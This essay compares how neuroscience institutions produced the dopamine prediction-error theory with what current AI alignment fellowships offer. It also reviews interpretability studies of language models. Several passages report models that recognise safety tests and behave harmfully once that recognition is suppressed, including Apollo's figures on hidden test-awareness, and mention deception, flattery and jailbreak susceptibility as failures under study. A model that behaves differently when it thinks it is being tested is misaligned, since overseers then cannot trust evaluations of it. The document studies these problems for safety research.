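A proposal in a single field, which scored 0, had a 20.5% chance of funding. The chance fell to 17.4% at a score of 0.5 and to 14.7% at the maximum score of 1. This penalty appeared in nearly every research field and remained after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the type of institution. Proposals with more named investigators did slightly better, so the problem was mixed subject matter rather than large teams.

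A proposal to explain dopamine recordings with an algorithm from computer science would probably have scored fairly high on interdisciplinarity, since the Australian classification puts computing and biology in separate divisions. The study doesn't show that reviewers were unfair, and Bromham and colleagues accept that interdisciplinary proposals may be worse on average, or less focused. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, gives more weight to peer review as a cause, and argues that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge how a project will combine its fields. Either way, someone who works between fields and depends on project grants should expect more rejections.

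That plausibly gives core funding an advantage, but it wasn't essential to the discovery, since neither Amherst nor Fribourg had much of it. Like Salk, both had funders who asked for little while the work was under way, and several kinds of funding can allow that.

Core funding probably matters more for training, because project grants rarely leave time to learn a second subject. An American programme tried to solve this problem.

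### The Sloan centres

In the early 1990s Charles Stevens, a professor at Salk, wanted more theorists in neuroscience. He proposed recruiting people trained in mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science and placing them in experimental laboratories. According to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*, he took the idea to Hirsch Cohen, a grant officer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds science and engineering.

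In 1994 the foundation set up centres at Salk, Brandeis University, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), New York University (NYU) and the University of California, San Francisco. They shared $7 million over three years, or about $470,000 a year each if split equally. The foundation renewed the grants in 1997. Jerome Swartz, an engineer who invented the handheld barcode scanner, later took over the programme through his own foundation. From 2002 he added more centres, including ones at Columbia, Yale and Harvard.

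The centres cannot have caused the dopamine theory, because the Salk group published its first abstract two years before they opened. They are still a useful comparison with the Gatsby Unit, which put its theorists together in one department, whereas the Sloan programme put them among experimenters. The Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology* describes the aim as making theory an integral part of neuroscience. Fellows met other theorists at a four-day summer meeting, which a different centre organised each year.

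Most of the Sloan money went to postdocs. Paul Miller, who directs the Brandeis centre, told The Transmitter that a laboratory head who pays a postdoc from a main grant needs that person to be productive immediately, whereas Sloan fellows had time to learn biology. Ann Kennedy, a former fellow, thinks her outside funding helped her get a postdoc in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, because he could try something new without risking his own grant.

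More than 100 postdocs came through the programme in over 30 years. The output of individual centres is harder to judge:

- The Swartz Foundation's *Del Mar, CA, July 26-29, 2003* (2003), a report on one summer meeting, counts more than 65 people, including 14 former postdocs with regular academic posts. The foundation had specially invited those 14, so they don't give a success rate.
- The same report notes that nearly all the theorists at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the site of a new centre, had come through the programme.
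- Brandeis University's *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis* names 31 former trainees and says they hold faculty positions, although one is an engineer at Qualcomm and another is a data manager at Johns Hopkins. It doesn't say how many people the centre trained.

The detail about Cold Spring Harbor suggests that one group of trainees went on to staff the next centre, which would have multiplied the number of trained people. But these accounts come from the funder, a host university and former participants, and none compares the fellows with similar physicists who didn't get a fellowship. Miller remembers only a handful of places doing computational neuroscience at the start and thinks almost every major research university now has someone with the skills. The centres may have caused some of that growth, but other institutions were also training people. They included Carnegie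 Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, which *Training Sites* lists as partners in a programme that ran from undergraduate summer training to doctorates.

The programme also trained people for a different pair of fields, turning physicists and mathematicians into neuroscientists. Its best-known topics included how neurons encode information and what underlies short-term memory. Few of its fellows needed to publish in machine learning. Those at NYU could still learn about it, because Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, worked nearby, as did Glimcher and Nathaniel Daw, who both studied reward. The Salk centre also helped to organise the 2003 workshop on rewards and game theory, according to the Swartz Foundation's report, and in that case its role as a host was more useful than its training.

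The Swartz Foundation told a grantee that it was closing the programme because of "financial constraints". The Transmitter found from tax filings that every year since 2012 the foundation had spent more than it took in. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor thinks the original goals have largely been achieved. He says neuroscientists used to complain that theorists were out of touch with data, a complaint he now rarely hears.

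### Only the successes have histories

This comparison includes the five settings because something important happened in each. Historians seldom write about laboratories that had the same arrangements but no famous result, and members of those laboratories give fewer interviews about how the arrangements worked.

Studying only successful laboratories can greatly distort the evidence. Imagine 240 laboratories, of which 200 have theorists in daily contact with biologists and 40 don't. Suppose one laboratory in 40 makes a major discovery in each group. Then five laboratories with theorists and one without make discoveries. A historian who looked only at those six might recommend hiring theorists, though they had made no difference.

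The five settings also aren't independent tests, because Dayan, Hassabis and Sutton each worked in more than one of them. One success helped create the next, partly because people who had already learned both fields moved from one setting to another. If Dayan had left research in 1993, several columns of the table might look different regardless of what the institutions did.

Evaluations of larger programmes have the same difficulty. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023* reviews about ten years of grants from an American government programme, covering citations, social media attention and the popularity of some of the resulting tools. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for impact incomplete because the review has no comparison group of other grants. Without one, we can't tell whether the same scientists would have written equally good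 papers with different funding.

Fribourg and Amherst offer the best protection against this problem in the dopamine story. Each spent years with only half of what it needed, so they can serve as partial failures. But there are only two such cases, and the history includes them because each eventually got the other half.

### How strong is the case for each condition?

The table ranks the conditions by strength of evidence and treats making the discovery separately from producing more people who could work in both fields.

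| Condition | For the discovery | For training more people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared quantity | Essential | Gives students a common problem | Strong for the discovery |
| Access to other people's data | Essential for the theorists | Useful | Strong for the discovery |
| Mathematical recruits who know some biology | Someone had to know both sides | Probably essential | Moderate, from the histories |
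| Theorists in daily contact | Helpful at the start | Probably helpful | Moderate, from studies of collaboration |
| Core funding | Not essential | Probably important | Moderate but indirect |
| Later jobs | Came too late to matter | Probably essential | Weak, with no comparison groups |
| A leader who sets an open problem | Helpful at Salk and Amherst | Unclear | Weak, from memories |

The shared quantity comes first because the theory appeared only where someone had both the equation and the recordings. This reasoning is partly circular, since if dopamine neurons had behaved differently, there would have been no match and nobody would be studying these institutions. A director can employ mathematicians for ten years but can't make nature contain a quantity that an algorithm already uses. Access to data is easier to arrange, as Schultz's published figures and a workshop talk gave theorists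 enough to work with.

Better studies support contact between theorists than support recruitment, including one with random assignment. Contact ranks lower because those studies measured joint papers and grant applications. Two laboratories can write a paper together without anyone in either learning the other's subject, so the results are weak evidence of how people become fluent in both fields. The evidence for recruitment is only a few histories, but they do concern fluency. Each complete version of the TD theory of dopamine involved someone who could work with the equation and had spent time among neuroscientists.

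Having a leader who sets an open problem ranks last, mainly because evidence against it would be hard to find. Barto and Montague both remember having that freedom, and both did well, but researchers who had it and found nothing would be unlikely to mention it in a public lecture.

Better evidence could move jobs and core funding up the table, and gathering it would not require a new experiment. The Sloan and Swartz centres opened in different years, from 1994 to at least 2007. A researcher could count how many theorists each university trained and hired before and after its centre opened, and compare the change with that at universities whose centres opened later. The comparison would be imperfect because the foundations chose strong universities, but it would follow the same logic as Catalini's study of the asbestos moves.

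## Which of those conditions do alignment programmes now offer?

A neuroscientist who wants to move into AI alignment in late 2026 can apply for several fellowships. Most last three or four months, while the Gatsby Unit gives its students a year just to learn a second field. Of the fellowships described here, only PIBBSS aims to recruit from sciences such as neuroscience, and none states what share of its fellows come from the brain and cognitive sciences.

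### A fellowship for people from other sciences

Since 2022, the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has paired researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors who work on AI safety. The non-profit that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

PrincInt held the summer 2026 round in London. PIBBSS (2026) invited doctoral students, postdocs and people with comparable experience to its first winter round, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Applicants didn't need a project, because the organisers match them with a mentor and work out a project during the interviews. Neuroscience was on a long list of welcome fields that also included ecology, linguistics and political theory, so a neuroscientist may find few other neuroscientists in a cohort of about 20.

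PIBBSS lists 12 fellows for its 2024 round and mentions neuroscience in describing only one project, Jan Bauer's study of the geometry of how language models learn from their prompts. Others worked on the mathematics of learning, cooperation between language models, or machine consciousness. More of the 12 may have trained in neuroscience, since the list describes their projects and not their degrees.

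Matthew Clarke came to that round from biomedical research. He studied sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to split a network's activity into features that each seem to stand for one thing. If two features were independent and each was active on 1% of words, they would be active together on only 0.01%. Clarke found that features are not independent, and that some are active together very often.

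Six of eight mentors rated the results of the 2024 round at 7 out of 10 or higher. The organisers thought fellows needed more technical help with experiments and more support afterwards. They dropped the closing retreat to save money and waited for funding before announcing the next round.

PrincInt offers longer support to a few people. It pays established researchers $6,000 to $10,000 a month to work as affiliates for 6 to 12 months. It has also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto, but only for research on the mathematics of interpretability.

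### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is much larger. It reports that it had trained 446 fellows before its summer 2026 round. It has seven tracks, ranging from experiments on AI models to policy and biosecurity, and its next cohort starts in January 2027. The main programme is short, but MATS reports that about 80% of fellows who recently applied for a 6 to 12 month extension received one, and that the extension paid $7,680 a month in the autumn 2026 round.

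An applicant from a distant field may have trouble getting in. An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data covers the summer 2026 round, when about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. For the track that runs experiments, the selectors used this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding up each applicant's score, they multiplied the mark for research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants both have 0.9 for research, 0.6 for technical execution and 0.8 for soft skills. The one with direct experience scores 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.78. The one from a distant field scores 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.60, and even a perfect mark for technical execution would raise that only to 0.74.

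The analysis doesn't classify neuroscience. Selectors might well treat experience analysing recordings from neurons as adjacent to interpretability, which would give the second applicant a score of about 0.71. MATS may also have dropped the formula, since applicants for the 2027 experimental track take standardised tests of research taste and technical skill.

Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in the pilot of its Fellows programme, and more than 200 have now taken part. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one to help shape. Anthropic requires neither a doctorate nor experience in machine learning, and says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields. A computational neuroscientist would fit the last group. The stipend is $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship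 Offers $3,850 a Week*. That comes to about $65,000 for the whole fellowship.

| | PIBBSS | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 3 months | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension | 4 months |
| Pay | $4,000 a month in London, with help for housing; $3,000 in Cape Town, with housing, weekday meals and a flight | $19,200 in winter 2027, with housing and food | About $65,000 in total |
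| Money for computing | Not stated | $24,000 | About $15,000 a month |
| Intake | About 20 a round | About 120 offers in summer 2026 | More than 200 since early 2025 |
| Share from brain and cognitive science | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mentors | AI safety researchers | Staff of AI companies and safety organisations | Anthropic researchers |
| Afterwards | More than 73 alumni in government, AI safety, universities or independent research | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Over 65% published their work; over 35% joined Anthropic |

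The last row shows that people who finish these programmes often stay in AI safety, but not how many still publish in the field they came from. A neuroscientist would have to do that to count as dual-trained.

### People who have moved

Jan Kirchner, for example, moved from neuroscience into alignment through one of these programmes. He had published research on how synapses cluster in the visual system, and his early writing on alignment drew on that literature, including evidence that artificial networks and brains develop similar representations. He is now a researcher at Anthropic. In a testimonial for PrincInt, he credits the fellowship with introducing him to the alignment community and giving him a foundation for alignment research, but he doesn't mention learning anything about combining the two fields.

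Some people may also enter interpretability research from university institutes that study both brains and machines. Thomas Fel went from a research fellowship at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which covers natural and artificial intelligence, to the interpretability company Goodfire, according to Kempner Institute's *Alumni*. His move suggests that companies will hire from such institutes. But the institute's list gives job titles, so it doesn't show whether he brought anything from the study of brains to his new job.

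### A brain theory inside a language model

A study of Claude, Anthropic's language model, provides better evidence that alignment research uses neuroscience. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested an idea from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain what happens when a person becomes aware of something. In his account, specialised parts of the brain do most of their work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all those parts can read, and the person can then talk about it and reason with it.

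Researchers who study awareness usually ask people to report what they noticed. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of activity that make a model ready to say something, whether or not it goes on to say it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at any layer is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how small changes to h affect what the model produces later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

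J = average of (change in the model's final state ÷ small change in h)

word scores = W × J × h

W is the fixed table the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each word. The full version also rescales J × h before applying W. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

The averaging matters because many patterns raise a word's score in only one setting. Suppose one pattern raises the score for "spider" by 5 in a single prompt and has no effect in the other 999. Its average effect is 0.005. Another pattern raises the score by 0.5 in every prompt, so its average is 0.5, a hundred times as large. The lens picks out the second pattern, which makes the model more likely to output "spider" in almost any context.

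Anthropic also published comments from outside experts. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the results. The patterns that the lens finds, together called the "J-space", account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. When the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed a 9 and then a 7, though Claude wrote neither.

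The researchers could also change the contents of the J-space. While Claude was reading a passage in Spanish, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked about the language, Claude answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. When they suppressed the strongest J-space patterns in other tests, Claude kept most of its basic abilities but had trouble with problems that took several steps of reasoning.

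This has direct uses in alignment. During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns behind those words, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways the test had otherwise missed. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions too.

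### Conditioning experiments in weeks

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's best-known account of how neurons could form a workspace, discussed a draft with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in late May and early June 2026. They suggested tests that researchers already use on people and animals, including trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the cue from the outcome it predicts. They argue that conditioning requires awareness when the gap lasts a second or two, but not when there is no gap.

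Lindsey proposed a version for Claude. Each sequence of words began with a cue that determined its last word, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made Claude worse at supplying the last word across longer gaps, but made no difference when the two words were next to each other.

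Another test used a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for France in the early part of the workspace, Claude could still name France but failed to avoid it about five times as often.

Schultz's group took about eight years to publish the blocking experiment that Dickinson had suggested. Dehaene and Naccache had a first answer about trace conditioning before Anthropic published the study on 6 July. Researchers can run and repeat such tests quickly on a model because they don't have to train an animal or reach a neuron with an electrode.

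### What the critics accept

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. In his commentary, he accepts that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He expects the lens to help suggest explanations for odd behaviour during safety checks, but also to give many false alarms.

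Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness think the study gives strong evidence that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between the two. The lens also selects patterns for their effects on what the model will say, so their wide effects are not very surprising.

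Erik Hoel makes a related point much more forcefully in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that if researchers define the workspace by what a model can report, finding that its contents are reportable tells them almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the workspace occupies the middle layers, but admitted that their boundary between it and the output layers was "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel also cites someone else's early analysis, in which several open models lacked the sharp division into input, workspace and output layers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, though he warns that the analysis wasn't an exact replication.

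His first objection is strong against any claim about consciousness. It's weaker against the Spanish experiment, because the definition of the lens doesn't require the swap to change Claude's answers about the passage while leaving its written Spanish unchanged.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a larger comparison, across 45 open models of language and images. Among language models from different families, the J-spaces were more alike in deeper layers and, up to about a billion parameters, in larger models. Using only a rotation to carry patterns from one language model into another gave 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear conversion. This makes the J-space look like a common feature of trained networks rather than a peculiarity of Claude, but it doesn't settle whether the J-space is a workspace.

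### Has anything gone back to neuroscience?

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research because it gives them a working version of their theory to test. In 1998, Dehaene and two colleagues predicted that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long-distance connections. In Claude, the J-space instead uses the same units as everything else, with many patterns overlapping. Dehaene and Naccache want researchers to use large-scale recordings from the prefrontal cortex to find out which arrangement the brain has.

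By the standard used for dopamine, this would become a contribution to neuroscience if the language-model results prompted someone to run an experiment. The question is older than the study, since monkey recordings published in 2022 had already hinted at overlapping patterns. The commentary proposes new work on brains but does not report any.

Brains and language models also differ greatly. Activity in a brain can circulate and sustain itself, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each new word. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts at a time, though further analysis reduced these to roughly six coherent ideas. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items.

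### Plans to start from the brain

The workspace researchers borrowed a theory to study an existing model, but other people want neuroscience to shape how developers build AI. In 2024 Patrick Mineault and colleagues published a roadmap for using ideas, data and tools from neuroscience to make AI safer, especially future systems that act on their own. They pointed out that animals explore their surroundings while keeping themselves alive. Their proposals included imitating the brain's representations, training AI systems on brain data and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret them.

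The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research, has invited proposals along similar lines. It wants to support "lo-fi" brain emulations, which would reproduce human-like thinking without fully copying the brain's structure. It argues that methods for recording from brains and mapping their connections are getting cheaper or better fast enough to make such work practical. Such a grant could pay for a project, but the recipient would still need to find colleagues who know the other field.

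Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay on phasic dopamine, has a more specific plan. He trained as a physicist and became interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence around 2018 or 2019. He studies how to control an AI that learns roughly the way a brain does. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the main need is to shape such a system's motivations so that it isn't "like a callous sociopath". He therefore also studies how the human brain produces social instincts such as compassion.

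Byrnes divides the open problems into those that look like normal neuroscience, those that look like normal computer science, and those that require researchers to talk explicitly about artificial general intelligence. This is a practical way to recruit help, because a neuroscientist could work on the neuroscience problems in an ordinary laboratory and publish in the usual journals, without applying for a fellowship or leaving the field.

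### How the programmes measure up

The table assesses the three fellowships against the seven conditions. The roadmap and Byrnes's plan don't have columns because they are research agendas without their own training programmes.

| Condition | PIBBSS | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits with strong mathematics and real exposure to biology | Partly: welcomes biologists and mathematicians, but doesn't require both | Partly: tests technical skill, not biology | Partly: looks to quantitative fields, not biology |
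| A leader who sets the problem and leaves the method open | Partly: fellow and mentor settle both | Partly: mentors set the agenda, and fellows become more independent | Yes: mentors pitch projects, and fellows shape them |
| Core funding | No | No, though an extension can last a year | No |
| Theorists in daily contact | Yes, for three months | Yes, but mainly with AI researchers | Yes, but mainly with AI researchers |
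| Access to other people's data | Yes for open AI models, not arranged for brains | Yes for open AI models, not arranged for brains | Yes for open AI models, not arranged for brains |
| A quantity both fields could calculate and measure | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Later jobs for people with both skills | Jobs in AI safety, with few signs of posts that need both | The same | The same, often at Anthropic |

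Access to AI models is the easiest condition to meet. Nanda found that the Jacobian lens works well with only ten short prompts, so a university group could probably afford to use it on an open model. The shared quantity is the hardest condition to meet, and a fellowship can't meet it through good recruiting. Researchers can calculate the J-space for a language model because they can change any number inside the model and follow the effects. Gurnee and colleagues swapped Spanish and French in a model. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping the contents of awareness in this way is still "a dream for neuroscientists".

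## What would stop alignment from repeating the exchange?

To repeat the exchange, alignment researchers would need a counterpart to the temporal-difference (TD) error, and copying an institution would not give them one. The counterpart would have to be a number that describes what an AI system values and means the same thing in a brain and in a model. Two candidates are an error signal inside language models and a pattern of activity that tracks a model's preferences.

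### Dopamine neurons in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Llama 3 70B simple reward-learning problems in its prompt. They found internal activity that closely matched TD prediction errors, although the model had only been trained to predict the next word. When they interfered with this activity, the effects suggested that the model was using it to compute the errors.

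Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, went further and called small sets of units in several models "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the value of a half-finished answer is the chance that the model will end up right. They estimated this chance by having the model finish the same answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If the model gets the right answer in 3 of 10 attempts starting before a paragraph and in 9 of 10 starting after it, the error for that paragraph, with γ = 1, is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Xu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to predict these errors from the model's activity, and found that a small fraction of the units was enough.

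They also switched off the top 1% of value neurons, one layer at a time, in a model that normally solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. Its accuracy fell to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Switching off random units made almost no difference. They tested factual recall in one layer, and it barely changed.

The parallel with the dopamine story is weaker than the names suggest. Schultz saw the pattern in his neurons before he had an equation, whereas this probe was designed to detect a TD error. The value neurons are also not very good at predicting success before the model begins to answer. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the length of the question alone scored 0.62. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary.

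A bigger problem for alignment is that the researchers chose correctness as the reward. A signal of this kind may show how likely a model is to get a sum right without showing what the model is trying to achieve. A model that meant to deceive someone might estimate its chance of succeeding equally well.

### A direction for preference

The other candidate starts from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, it should also choose A over C. When its choices are consistent in this way, researchers can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model chooses the outcome with the higher utility in each pair.

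Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for that number inside two open models. This was a MATS project, so it also shows what an existing fellowship can produce. They had each model choose between pairs drawn from 6,000 tasks, calculated the utilities, and fitted a simple formula:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers representing the model's internal state just after it has read a task, w is a list of weights that defines what they call the preference vector, and b is a constant. On unseen tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

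Adding the vector to Gemma's activity on one task and subtracting it on the other could also change the model's choices, moving the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Telling the model to play an evil character reversed the sign of the readout. The default assistant rated harmful tasks 4.52 points below matched harmless ones, while the evil character rated them 1.15 points above. A probe that used only the text didn't change sign, so the vector seems to carry information about what the model favours in its current role.

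That is closer to what alignment researchers want, but several results count against treating it as a shared quantity. The same method of control didn't work in the larger Qwen model. When the researchers retrained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of telling a model to play a part, a probe from the normal assistant was almost useless for predicting the sadist's preferences. The direction isn't unique either, since other probes at right angles to it also predict choices. A change in preferences doesn't by itself rule out a shared quantity, because an animal's values change too, for instance when it is no longer thirsty. But a physiologist can measure thirst separately, and there is no comparable measure of which character a model is playing.

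The more damaging evidence suggests that a model's utilities don't affect the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and then set them writing and translation tasks. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the piece written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the utilities had predicted 94% of the models' other choices between outcomes.

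When asked directly to try hard, the models won 76.8% of comparisons against their ordinary writing, and they did worse when a win would pay for something harmful. So neither insensitive judges nor models that ignore every consequence can explain the null result. The result suggests that a number can describe how a model chooses between two options without describing anything the model works for. The seven models did not include the two that Gilg and colleagues studied, so nobody has yet checked whether the preference vector has the same weakness.

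The consistency is also in doubt when the questions involve amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for things. If a model answers that someone would pay $10 for a mug and $7 for a pen, it should also answer that the person would pay $3 to swap the pen for the mug. The models' answers departed from this rule enough that no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. These answers were about other people's preferences, so they are only weak evidence about a model's own. Amounts matter here because dopamine researchers needed to subtract one value from another.

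### One experiment on two kinds of subject

A convincing experiment could have volunteers and a language model each rank some charities, then learn by trial which symbols on a screen lead to a donation to which charity. Suppose one volunteer's choices give charity A a utility of 8 and charity B a utility of 2. If a symbol that has always led to a donation to A suddenly leads to a donation to B, that person's prediction error is 2 − 8 = −6. For a volunteer whose utilities are reversed, the same event gives 8 − 2 = +6. Both have seen the same symbols and words, so a signal that differs in sign between them can't be a response to the content alone.

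The experiment would need at least four things:

- a formula that the researchers fix before they look at any recordings
- the same task, with enough trials, for the brain and the model
- an intervention that changes the signal and then changes later choices
- a test outside the task, such as whether the signal predicts how hard the subject works for a cause

All four are possible now in a model, though Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that the last would probably fail. In people, researchers could look for the signal with a scanner, but they can't switch it on and off as precisely as Steinberg and colleagues did in rats. They could do that in animals, but animals can't be asked to value charities, so the experiments would have to use juice or food instead, and nobody could be sure that the result carried over to the values that matter.

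Dopamine research also began with a narrow kind of reward, juice given to monkeys. The prediction error was useful even though it didn't measure what a monkey cared about in general. Alignment researchers might likewise learn something useful from a signal that covers one kind of reward, as long as they don't mistake it for a measure of a system's values.

### What outsiders can open

Alignment researchers have a clear advantage in recording. Schultz recorded one neuron at a time, but anyone with an open model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can record all of its activity as often as they like.

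Researchers can remotely read and alter the internal activity of large open models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), without owning the computers needed to run them. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for the service, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models up to Llama-3.1-405B, which is far too large for an ordinary laboratory's machines. An abstract about the tools, *NDIF*, compares these interventions with lesions and with the use of light to control neurons, so neuroscientists should recognise them.

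Outside researchers can examine the internals of only some of the strongest models. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared eight companies. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published the weights of only less capable models. For Anthropic, it noted that one outside researcher had received the same access as an employee in 2024. An edition from July described Anthropic's usual offer to outside safety researchers as $1,000 in model credits, sometimes more. These credits let researchers query the models but not examine their internals.

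*Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post, reported that in late June 2026 the public could not buy access to the companies' most powerful models. Its author expected some of them to be released within weeks, but thought the gap in access between employees and outsiders could grow. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, whose partners it chose mainly because an attack on their software could be catastrophic. One reply to the post points out that these partners don't seem to include safety researchers. Other commenters complain that the filters on Fable 5, which was available to ordinary customers, sometimes blocked legitimate safety work.

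Specialist evaluators get more access, but companies decide how much. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for wider access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Apollo's main worry is that models can tell when someone is testing them. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its internal activity found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5%. An evaluator who saw only the text would have missed most of those cases. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but these figures support its argument.

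European rules may help a little. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, teams evaluating the riskiest models should have adequate access, including to the models' internal activity where appropriate. Apollo Research reads this as covering a company's own evaluators and wants governments to extend it to outsiders. Even if they did, the access would be for safety tests, so a neuroscience department with an open question about values would not be entitled to it.

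This may not matter for an exchange of ideas at first. Demircan, Xu and Gilg all worked on open models, and a good theory of values could start in one, just as the dopamine theory started in a monkey with a lever. It would be harder to find out later whether the theory holds in the systems people are worried about. The preference vector controlled choices in a model with 27 billion parameters but not in one with 122 billion, so we can't assume that a theory that holds in one model will hold in another.

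### Pay and permission to publish

Doctoral students and Anthropic fellows are both trainees, so their pay is a useful comparison. A fellow on $3,850 a week earns the Gatsby Unit's 2021 annual student stipend in about eight and a half weeks (at $1.35 to the pound). The stipend figure is five years old and tax-free, so the real gap is smaller, but still large. Company researchers who have finished their training presumably earn more than fellows. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to contribute ideas.

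Universities can compete by offering freedom, including the freedom to publish. The evidence on how much of that freedom companies allow is mixed. Most of Anthropic's fellows have published their work, and Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. But outsiders can't repeat one of their experiments because it used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has.

Outsiders who depend on a company's goodwill may also have to watch what they disclose. In the replies to *Model access for third parties*, someone asked an employee of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, whether METR could say how much access it had. The employee replied that METR could probably share some things, but said they didn't remember the exact policy. The employee also thought METR would object publicly, usually in its report on the model, if a company denied it access it needed,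 and said that METR keeps editorial control.

This matters more for an exchange between fields than for ordinary research. Montague and Dayan built their theory from figures that Schultz had published, without asking anyone. If a company had owned the recordings, Montague and Dayan would first have needed to know that they existed. The best remedy available is probably a joint appointment like Kim Stachenfeld's, though it doesn't oblige the company to release anything.

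### A doctorate that ends in 2031

A four-year doctorate that opened in autumn 2027 would graduate its first students in 2031. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when those students would be about six months into the program. A company's target is weak evidence of what will happen, but automated alignment research has already begun. Chen and colleagues have the most relevant results.

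Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix ten known failures in small open models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get round a model's safeguards. For each failure, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them, with about 30 minutes on one processor for each attempt. Each method was scored on the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, using the geometric mean across several tests so that Claude couldn't do well by fixing one and neglecting the rest. With two tests, a method that closed 40% of the gap on each would score 0.4, while one that closed 80% on the first and nothing on the second would score 0.

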